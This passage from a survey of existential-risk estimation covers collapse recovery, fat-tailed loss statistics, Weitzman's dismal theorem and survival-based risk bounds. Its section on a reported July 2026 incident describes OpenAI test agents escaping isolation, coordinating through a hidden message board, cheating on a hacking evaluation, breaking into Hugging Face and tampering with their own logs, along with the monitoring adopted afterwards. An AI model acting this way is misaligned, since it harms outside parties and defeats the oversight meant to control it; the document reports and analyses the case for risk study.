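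Burton objects to treating existential catastrophes as events that either happen or don't, because each would result from a process and its probability would change as that process went on. An asteroid, for example, is on a collision course long before it hits. He worries that a yes-or-no approach distracts from the stages at which people could still intervene. This is a useful correction, since people can learn from the early stages of a catastrophe even if not from its end. It helps less if the process is very fast or nobody can see it.

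### Recovering from a collapse

Some global disasters might destroy governments, industry and trade without killing everyone, and nobody could be sure beforehand whether the survivors would ever rebuild. Bostrom was also unsure how long they would last. He suggested that people returned to the Stone Age by a nuclear war might be no harder to wipe out than any other animal.

There is little research on recovery, and it relies on history, models and rough estimates. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population. Even the worst would leave about 800,000 people. She thought it very unlikely that any of these disasters would lead directly to extinction within a generation, partly because survivors could live for a time on supplies left behind. She did not try to determine whether the survivors would ever rebuild an industrial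 economy.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues that the survivors of a global collapse would probably rebuild civilization. The Black Death provides some evidence for this. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, yet European societies survived and later grew richer. But MacAskill worries that a second industrial revolution could be much harder than the first if people burn most of the coal that is easy to reach.

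Nuclear winter would be a more severe test, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Boyd and Wilson, who criticised national risk registers, also studied which island societies might survive such conditions and found that Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow enough food for their populations.

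These studies make extinction after a collapse look less likely than one might assume. They provide weaker evidence about recovery, since no industrial civilisation has collapsed worldwide and then rebuilt. Farmers in medieval Europe also knew how to live without electricity, imported fertiliser or spare parts, whereas most people in rich countries today do not.

### AI as a normal technology

For artificial intelligence, the dispute is mainly about whether society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will, because companies have to turn new methods into products and organisations then have to change how they work, a process that took decades with electricity. Regulators can respond to failures along the way. They introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading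 after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI systems that act against the intentions of their developers or users. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to get them as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They say organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They recognise that a system might behave well during testing and cause harm once it had more power, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

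They also call catastrophic misbehaviour of this kind a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help us find out. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty, so astronomers didn't have to wait for a possible collision to find out. But astronomers already had a reliable way to measure an orbit, and nobody has a comparable way to predict how a much more capable AI system would behave.

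Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, than restrict who can build powerful AI. In their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they give the example of internet worms, programs that copied themselves across networks and caused billions of dollars of damage. The worms led to safer operating systems, faster repairs and payments to people who reported faults. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Society can build defences like these after a disaster if engineers survive, but it can't recover from extinction.

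The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and argues against giving speculative risks a low priority. If AI spreads quickly, people will have less time to act on the lessons of one failure before the next.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A serious AI failure in July 2026 partly tests these views. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It ran many agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation controls, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers or working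 out how it was scored.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that campaigns on AI risk, reports in *'Warning shots' for AI* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face locked the last of them out on 13 July, and the attack did no major damage to its systems or customers.

Some experts thought the first reports exaggerated the danger. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards for the test, but he still called the incident a wake-up call. In *'Primarily a PR story'*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI was advertising the power of its technology by stressing its dangers. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses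 for ChatGPT. We can therefore infer less from the incident about products on sale, although the models did intrude into another company.

Smaller failures had come first. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again. OpenAI noticed nothing more until 19 July, when agents broke into one of its computer clusters. 80,000 Hours adds that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, which became known only in September.

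People could also have foreseen the danger without any of these failures. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the research group Epoch AI already expected leading models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and tests of hacking ability. OpenAI had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests.

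In response to the attack, OpenAI quarantined the main model involved, delayed its largest planned training run and isolated its test systems more strictly. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Other organisations learned from it too, as engineers at 400 plants would learn from an accident at one. Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, its rival Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three intrusions by its own models. More than 40 companies and other organisations formed an alliance to share defensive tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the members were frustrated because Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with the leading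 American models and had relied on Chinese ones.

It's too early to say how well these measures will work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved that monitoring with hindsight from the attack, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, found that AI analysis was often wrong or missing key details. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt this defence.

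Learning can also take a long time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that we should welcome accidents like the rogue-agent attack because they reveal weaknesses while the damage is still limited. It compares the attack with the Morris worm, a program a student released in 1988 to measure the size of the internet. A bug made the worm spread far faster than he expected, and it infected about a tenth of the machines online. An official emergency response team was set up within five weeks, but it began with four part-time workers, and building a wider response network took until about 2005. The essay warns that we won't have that long with AI.

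The incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the model failed before anyone had trusted it with important decisions, and its developer withdrew it. But they expect AI's risks to come mainly from deployment, and OpenAI never intended to release this model. It was still inside a laboratory, so slow adoption by businesses could not have protected Hugging Face from it.

We also can't tell from the incident whether smaller failures would come before the worst one. If AI is a normal technology, we should expect a series of survivable accidents that lead to better safeguards. We might see the same accidents if AI is heading for catastrophe, up to the point where a system can do irreversible damage or conceal what it is doing. Some of the agents in July tried to tamper with the logs of their own activity and partly succeeded. A more capable system might hide its failures well enough that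 nobody learns from them.

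## Loss distributions dominated by the largest event

Earlier, smaller disasters can be a poor guide to how much harm a hazard will do in the long run, even if they are well recorded. If the hazard's losses have a heavy tail (often called a "fat tail"), a record without any of the few enormous events makes the hazard look much milder than it is.

If the tallest person alive walked into a room of 1,000 people, the average height would hardly change, but if the richest person did, the average wealth would jump to hundreds of millions of dollars. This is because wealth has a heavy tail and adult height has a thin one. If disasters are more like wealth than height, expected loss depends mostly on events that a short record will probably not contain.

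### The Pareto law

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe incomes:

P(loss above x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss the analyst counts, and the exponent α controls how quickly larger losses become rare. A loss ten times as large is 1,000 times as rare if α is 3, but only about 13 times as rare if α is 1.1.

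When α is greater than 1, the average loss is m × α/(α − 1), and the worst fraction p of events causes a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total loss.

| Exponent α | Average loss | Share of all loss from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 × m | 5% |
| 2 | 2 × m | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3 × m | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 × m | 66% |
| 1 or less | No finite value | Not defined |

A planner who ignored the worst 1% of events would leave out about a twentieth of expected losses if the tail exponent α is 3, and about two-thirds if it is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. The average of any actual record is still finite, but it tends to keep rising as more events are added.

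The exponent also determines the average size of the losses that exceed a safety threshold. Under a Pareto law, this average is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, however high the threshold is. Suppose two insurers each hold just enough capital to meet the 1-in-200 rule. In years when losses exceeded that capital, the average loss would be 1.5 times capital for an insurer with an α of 3 and 11 times capital for one with an α of 1.1, even though both meet the same safety standard.

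### Why a sample average is usually too low

Suppose an analyst has records of 100 disasters from a Pareto law with α = 1.1 and minimum loss m. The true average loss is 11 × m. About one disaster in 100 is worse than 66 × m, and these disasters contribute about two-thirds of the true average. But 37% of such records would contain no disaster that large, and the average loss in those records would be only about 3.8 × m.

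Roughly nine records in ten would give an average below the true one, while the tenth would contain an extremely large event and give an average far above it. These errors would cancel out over many records, but there is only one historical record.

### Deaths in epidemics

Epidemics can have heavy-tailed death tolls because infections multiply. An outbreak that doubles 20 times infects about a million people, and one that doubles 30 times infects about a billion. Taleb (2020) notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the growth rates of epidemics can have a thin tail while their death tolls follow a Pareto law with no finite average.

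Suppose an epidemic has killed e^(rT) people after a time T, and that the growth rate r varies between epidemics so that P(r above y) = e^(−by). The death toll exceeds x when r exceeds ln(x)/T. The probability of this is e^(−b ln(x)/T), or x^(−b/T), which is a Pareto law with exponent b/T. Exponential growth turns modest differences in growth rate into enormous differences in deaths. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, so this pattern can't hold for arbitrarily large death tolls.

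In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb looked for a heavy tail in the death tolls of 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths on their list. Adding the plague of Justinian, Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS brings the share to about 82%.

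They fitted a Pareto-type curve to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the list, and got an estimate equivalent to an exponent of about 0.62. With that exponent, an epidemic that kills ten times as many people is only about four times as rare, and the curve's average death toll is infinite.

The average death toll can't be infinite, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescale the tolls with a formula that barely changes those far below the world population, which was then about 7.7 billion, but stretches those near it so much that 7.7 billion becomes infinity. They fit the curve to the rescaled tolls and then convert the result back. This gives an estimated average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the 200,000 threshold, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. When smaller epidemics are included,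 the estimated average is 7 million and the recorded average is 4.9 million.

Old death tolls are often little more than guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb repeated the estimate 10,000 times, randomly changing every toll by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times, leaving out up to seven epidemics. The exponent stayed below 1. They concede that more data on the deadliest epidemics might bring it above 1, which would make the average finite.

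They also describe pandemics as a potentially existential risk, but the statistics are much less informative here. The Black Death killed about 35% of the people then alive, equivalent to 2.7 billion deaths today. Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that more than a third of epidemics at least that deadly would kill 90% or more of humanity. This result comes from how the formula stretches the scale near the limit, not from evidence about disease. Beckstead and Ord's argument that natural selection restrains natural pathogens would suggest a smaller share.

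Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fit them equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Very large tolls are still common, but their probability eventually falls faster than under a Pareto law, and the average is always finite. When Corral generated artificial epidemics from the log-normal distribution, Cirillo and Taleb's tests could not distinguish them from the real ones.

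He also found large gaps in the record. Between 735 and 1485, the list has only one epidemic, the Black Death. Cirillo and Taleb had tested for gaps by leaving out epidemics at random, but this can't correct for epidemics that were never listed.

Corral's result weakens the claim that the true average is infinite more than it weakens the claim that the recorded average is too low. The parameters he reports imply that his log-normal curve has an average of roughly 26 million deaths, more than five times the recorded average. Over half of this comes from impossible epidemics that would kill more people than are alive, but capping every toll at 7.7 billion still leaves an average of about 14 million. Under either curve, the true average is probably higher than the recorded one, though 72 epidemics are too few to show how much higher.

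In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used four centuries of records to study how often large epidemics occur and how severe they are. To compare epidemics from different periods, they measured each one's intensity as its deaths divided by the world population and by its duration. They found that the rate of epidemics varied widely over time, and that the probability of an epidemic fell only slowly as its intensity increased.

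In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated the chance of an epidemic as intense as Spanish flu at between 0.27% and 1.75% a year, depending on the period since 1600. If the rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one in a century would be between 24% and 83%. They also estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would happen more than once every 12,000 years on average, or a little over 0.8% per century, even if a vaccine or treatment took only a year to arrive. This is a long extrapolation, since Spanish flu was the most intense epidemic in their record and killed only a few per cent of the world's people.

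The past rate may also be too low. Marani and his co-authors estimate that the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic could as much as triple in the coming decades, as environmental change exposes people to more animal diseases.

### Deaths in war

Cirillo and Taleb had earlier used the same method on war deaths, in a dispute over whether the world is becoming more peaceful. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run, citing in part the absence of a world war since 1945. In a 2016 study of conflicts over 2,000 years, Cirillo and Taleb found that war deaths had a very heavy tail and that the largest wars came far apart, so a gap of seventy years was no evidence of a trend.

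In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and also found a heavy tail. He used battle deaths without adjusting for population growth, whereas Cirillo and Taleb included other kinds of conflict and also rescaled deaths to the modern population. He calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change.

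Clauset disagrees with Cirillo and Taleb more about methods and how firmly to state the conclusion than about the conclusion itself. Clauset allows that the world may really have become safer, even though the record is too short to show it. Cirillo and Taleb deny that the data give any basis for talking about a trend. On either view, a long quiet spell is weak evidence of safety when the largest events are rare and cause most of the harm.

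### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when nobody can learn enough about the tail of the loss distribution.

Weitzman's model has two dates, today and about two centuries from now. C is consumption per person at the later date, after subtracting any damage from climate change, with today's level set at 1. Weitzman asks how much consumption people today should be willing to give up to guarantee one extra unit at the later date. He uses this amount to measure how much the uncertainty harms them.

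The price depends on how badly people would need the extra unit, and people who already have more need it less. Weitzman uses a standard formula that values the unit at C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. He takes 2 as a plausible figure for η. If consumption fell to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit would be worth 100 times as much as it is now. If it fell to a hundredth, the unit would be worth 10,000 times as much. Apart from a discount for time, the price is the average of this value over all possible futures.

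Suppose that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve of known width. Disastrous falls in consumption are then so improbable that the average is finite, and most economic analysis goes no further. But researchers have to estimate the width from limited data, and it may be larger than they think. A careful forecaster therefore has to average over all possible widths, weighting each by the evidence for it. The wide curves have little effect on the middle of the combined forecast, but they account for nearly all of its extremes.

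The combined forecast follows a Student-t distribution. It can look almost identical to a bell curve in the middle, but its tail falls off more slowly, as a power law. In Weitzman's model that power is n + k, where n is the number of observations and k represents how much researchers knew beforehand. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

Let z be the size of the fall in the logarithm of consumption. As z grows, its probability shrinks as a power of z, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. If the power is 10, doubling z from 10 to 20 makes such a fall about 1,000 times less likely. But with η at 2, it also makes an extra unit about 485 million times more valuable. Whatever the power is, the growth in value eventually outweighs the drop in probability, so the average value has no finite limit.

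Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. The result is suspect because a fall of z = 10 would leave people with about 1/22,000 of today's consumption, and everyone would starve long before consumption fell that far. Weitzman therefore put a floor under consumption to represent the end of civilisation. To set the floor, he needed to know how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction.

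V is the share of its consumption a society would give up to remove a small chance of being destroyed, divided by that chance. If V is 1,000, the society would give up about 1% of its consumption to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance. Economists estimate a similar number for individuals by studying what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and Weitzman puts it at very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. With η at 2, a V of 100 sets the floor on consumption at about 1% of today's level, and a V of 1,000 sets it at about 0.1%. This floor makes the price of protection finite for any given V. The formal theorem is that the price rises without limit as V does.

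### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, thought that the theorem needed very strong assumptions. The first one he examines in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. He imagines that we could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the world. Under Weitzman's formula without a floor, we should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it were one in a number with a million zeros. Nordhaus points out that societies actually tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

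The theorem also requires a heavy enough tail. In a simplified version, Nordhaus assumes that consumption itself has a Pareto tail and finds that the price of protection is infinite only if η is greater than the Pareto exponent plus one. To estimate the exponent, he examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at 1.1% of cases, but most of his estimates of the exponent were between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal risk aversion.

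These data are less reassuring than they seem. The exponent was 4.2 for economic disasters in general but about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, so the tail looked heavier for larger falls. The most extreme cases all came from one country, Liberia. Each of these collapses happened while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, which would not be true of a global catastrophe.

Nordhaus also argues that researchers often know more about the tail than Weitzman's model allows. Weitzman worried that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might eventually warm the world by 20°C. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to argue that the warming could not exceed about 12°C. Such a firm limit keeps the price finite.

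His most practical objection is that the theorem contains no policies, so it may show that a danger is extremely bad without showing what to do about it. If no available policy could prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, for example, those impacts should not affect which policy we choose.

### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, dismissed infinity as "a side show". He agreed that limiting losses or cutting off the tail removes it. His concern was that the answer would then depend on the choice of limit, and that there is little evidence to guide that choice.

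He gives two curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, so evidence about moderate warming can hardly distinguish between them. But the Pareto curve gives a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, while the bell curve gives a chance of about 1 in 1.4 million, about 20,000 times smaller. Many economists had used thin-tailed curves, such as the bell curve, without giving much thought to the choice.

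Weitzman also considers two experts who disagree about which curve is right. A policymaker who gives each a 50% chance of being right should put the chance of 10°C at about 0.7%. That is half the Pareto figure but 10,000 times the bell curve's, so the expert with the heavier tail has far more influence on the decision. Weitzman admits this may look unfair.

People could use the same reasoning to exaggerate almost any danger, since someone can always propose a heavier tail. Weitzman responds in his 2009 paper that analysts have to judge case by case how much they know about a danger. This is sensible, but it means that analysts can't use the theorem alone to decide which dangers deserve special treatment.

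### What survives once losses have a limit

Weitzman's formulas show how a limit affects the price of protection. Suppose a society faces a given chance of falling to the floor and could pay to eliminate that chance. With η at 2, the most it should pay is as follows.

| Value placed on survival (V) | To remove a 0.5% chance | To remove a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% of consumption | 0.01% |
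| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

Every figure in the table is finite, and the right-hand column largely answers Nordhaus's asteroid example. A society with a limit on its losses would not spend most of its income on a one-in-a-million risk. But the figures in the 0.5% column range from a third of consumption to nearly all of it, depending on V, which nobody knows how to measure. People who count the loss of future generations would choose a much higher V than those who count only the people alive now.

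Nordhaus distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance with the example of a building code that keeps houses a certain distance from a fault line. Planners might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then include rarer and rarer ones. In some cases the safe distance hardly changes. Under weak tail dominance, it grows at first but eventually levels off, so the rare earthquakes affect the decision without dominating it. Under strong tail dominance, it never levels off. The dismal theorem describes strong tail dominance, but if losses have a limit, tail dominance can be weak at most.

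If most of the expected loss is in the tail, a planner who leaves out "highly unlikely extremes", as the British risk register does, may be leaving out most of the problem. The register's open-ended top score for deaths has a similar effect. Weitzman objected to such cut-offs in climate economics, arguing that a small and imprecise probability is not zero.

However, these faults can be corrected without a separate approach to existential risk. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that deals specifically with the largest events. Cirillo and Taleb recommend it for pandemics, and note that the Dutch have used it to decide how high to build their sea defences.

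### When there is no curve to extend

An analyst who extrapolates from past epidemics assumes that the next one will start and spread in much the same way. Assuming that the future will resemble the past is often reasonable for natural hazards such as asteroids, which worried Weitzman relatively little. He was much more worried about climate change, which he called a "first-ever planetary experiment", although he still had physics and 22 studies of warming to work from.

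Genetically modified crops had no history of disasters to extrapolate from. Weitzman thought a catastrophe extremely unlikely, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and the wild plants that survived would probably outcompete anything bred for human purposes. Taleb and colleagues, who want to restrict these crops, take heavy tails just as seriously but judge the biology differently.

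There may be even less relevant data for newer technologies. An analyst could use the exponent for natural epidemics to estimate the risk from engineered ones, but a designer could remove whatever has kept natural diseases in check. AI systems have already caused some accidents, but a curve fitted to small break-ins and outages would be of little use in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that happened by a different mechanism. In Weitzman's model, the thickness of the tail depends on n + k, the number of observations plus the strength of prior knowledge. For a new kind of catastrophe, n is zero, so the estimate depends entirely on what the analyst believed beforehand.

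## What a record without extinction can show

Humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for at least 200,000 years without dying out. Our ancestors probably wouldn't have lasted that long if the yearly risk of extinction from these hazards had been high, so their survival puts an upper limit on that risk. A longer record gives a lower limit, so the limit is low for natural hazards and much higher for nuclear weapons. For a technology that is only a few years old, the limit is too high to be of much use.

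### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated this ceiling for all natural hazards together. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

where μ is the annual risk. With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is less than one in a million. With an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, it is about 10%. They conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second.

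The ceiling covers hazards nobody has thought of, because our ancestors survived those too. An analyst who instead added up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and so on could never be sure the list was complete.

The 10% is the chance of surviving this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high. To estimate how likely such a high risk is, you also need a view of how likely it was before you looked at the record. If you initially thought the risk was equally likely to be 1 in 87,000 or 1 in 100 million, the 200,000 years of survival should lower your probability for the higher figure to about 9%. If you initially thought the higher figure was ten times as likely as the lower one, you would end up at about 50%. The 1-in-14,000 ceiling depends much less on your initial view, since only someone who began with odds of about a million to one in favour of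 such a high risk would still take it seriously.

Other evidence is consistent with these ceilings. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species is 1.8 extinctions per million years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. The median species of hominin (humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with them. One estimate is that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years, so our ancestors would have lived through about a dozen. They probably survived because eruptions of this size don't usually threaten the whole species.

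The ceiling applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it does not apply to risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war, biological warfare and man-made climate change. It can still help us assess a natural hazard that modern life has made worse. If a natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping us out each year, then air travel and other modern conditions must have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they used to be.

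### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The observed frequency over the 81 years since then is zero, but nobody should conclude that the risk is zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the estimated chance that it happens in the next trial is

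(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no uses in 81 years, Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The rule assumes at the outset that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Many statisticians prefer a starting assumption named after Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. The formula then becomes (s + ½)/(n + 1), and the estimate is about 0.6% a year. Both calculations use the same record, so the difference comes entirely from what the analyst assumed before looking at it.

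The chance of at least one nuclear use in the next 100 years is 55% under Laplace's rule and 33% under the Jeffreys assumption. Both figures are lower than you would get by applying today's annual estimate to every year of the century, because each further year without nuclear use would lower the estimate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method also gives an upper bound on the risk of nuclear use. The table compares that bound with their results for natural extinction and with the bound for a hypothetical technology that has gone five years without a catastrophe.

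| Record without the event | Annual risk that would leave such a record 10% of the time | Annual risk that would leave it one time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years of a new technology | 37% | 94% |
| 81 years without nuclear use in war | 2.8% | 16% |
| 200,000 years of modern humans | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, counting older fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
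| 2 million years of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The record is hard to reconcile with a 5% annual risk of nuclear use, but it is consistent with a risk of either 2% or 0.01%. Those two risks have very different implications for policy.

With a very short record, the rules give answers that almost nobody would accept. After one year without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule puts the risk for the following year at 33%, and the Jeffreys version puts it at 25%. These figures come almost entirely from the starting assumptions.

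### Which years to count

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a comparable past period or group of cases. The analyst has to decide what is comparable, and statisticians call the chosen set of cases the reference class.

The 81-year count for nuclear weapons starts just after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Including 1945 would give one year of use in 82, which doubles the Laplace estimate to 2.4% and triples the Jeffreys estimate to 1.8%. One argument for leaving 1945 out is that only one country had the bomb then, and it had no reason to fear retaliation. But 1945 is also the only evidence of a government deciding to use nuclear weapons. Starting the count in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, would give nearly the same estimates as starting just after the bombings.

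The analyst also has to choose the event. "Nuclear use" includes both a single small weapon fired at a ship and an all-out war between the United States and Russia. Neither is the same as human extinction, and 81 years without use provide no evidence about how many people would survive either.

Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, rather than of *Homo sapiens*, lowers the upper limit on the estimated extinction risk by a factor of ten. But several species in the genus died out while the genus itself continued, so its survival is a questionable guide to the risk facing any one species.

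Even a well-chosen record can mislead if conditions have changed. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has risen from one to nine. The number of warheads climbed to around 70,000 in the 1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000. The survival formula still works when the risk varies, but the ceiling then applies to the average over the whole period, so this year's risk could be well above it.

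An example from physics shows how far a past record can understate future risk. In some theories, empty space could collapse into a state of lower energy. This vacuum decay would start at one point and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so if the risk were constant, we might infer that the average wait is at least about 14 billion years. But the decay has to start close enough to reach us, and when the universe was young, there had been much less space and time in which that could happen. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (2015) calculates that the rate in the distant future will be about 56 times the past average, which reduces the minimum average wait to roughly 250 million years. A 56-fold error matters little for a danger this remote, but it would matter a great deal in an estimate of the risk of nuclear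 war.

### What near misses add

President Kennedy thought the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. If he was right, that crisis alone would account for an average risk of 0.4% to 0.6% a year over the 81 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use his odds to compare nuclear and natural risks. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, his odds would put the risk of extinction in 1962 at more than four times their most cautious upper limit for all natural hazards. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and Kennedy's odds were a subjective estimate made in the middle of a crisis.

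Counting near misses barely changes the estimated yearly chance of war. Analysts can estimate how often a crisis or false alarm happens, then multiply this by the chance that it leads to war, as an engineer does with a fault tree. Suppose there had been ten serious near misses in 81 years. Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next one leads to war at 1/12, and multiplying by 10/81 gives about 1% a year. The Jeffreys version gives a little under 0.6%. These are nearly the same as the estimates that ignored near misses. Using twenty near misses instead of ten would make little difference, because each additional peaceful near miss raises the estimated frequency of near misses but lowers the estimated chance that one leads to war.

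Near misses change the estimate much more if investigators can find out how close each one came, rather than just count them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The danger was very high if most officers in his position would have reported an attack and their superiors would have launched missiles in response, but much lower if later checks would have caught the mistake. Historians can look for evidence about this in training manuals, interviews and command procedures, but only for incidents that governments have disclosed.

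### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat the record of survival as ordinary evidence, because people can only examine a history that they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The "shadow" in the title refers to the histories that nobody is around to see.

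Ćirković had already set out the mathematics with a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). He assumes a 50% chance that a huge volcanic eruption occurred in some past period, and a 10% chance that humanity would survive it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and only 50 of these, about 9%, would have an eruption in their past, although the true probability was 50%.

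In general, the probability of a past eruption, given that people have survived, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing P by this gives what Ćirković calls the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

This factor is 5.5 for his numbers. It grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, reaching 50.5 if Q, the chance of survival, is 0.01, and becomes infinite if nobody could survive. It can't be greater than 1/Q, so for a disaster people would survive half the time, the shadow could hide at most half the risk.

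Ćirković recommends looking for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. His example is Tau Ceti, a star older than the Sun that may have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it. Any Earth-like planet there would probably suffer many more impacts than Earth has. The Moon's craters are useful for the same reason, since an asteroid that hit the Moon would not have threatened our survival.

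### Why a late planet is reassuring

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to find a limit on how often cosmic catastrophes occur that this bias could not affect. They pointed out that our survival seems compatible even with a universe where vacuum decay sterilises a typical region every 10,000 years, if we have been extremely lucky.

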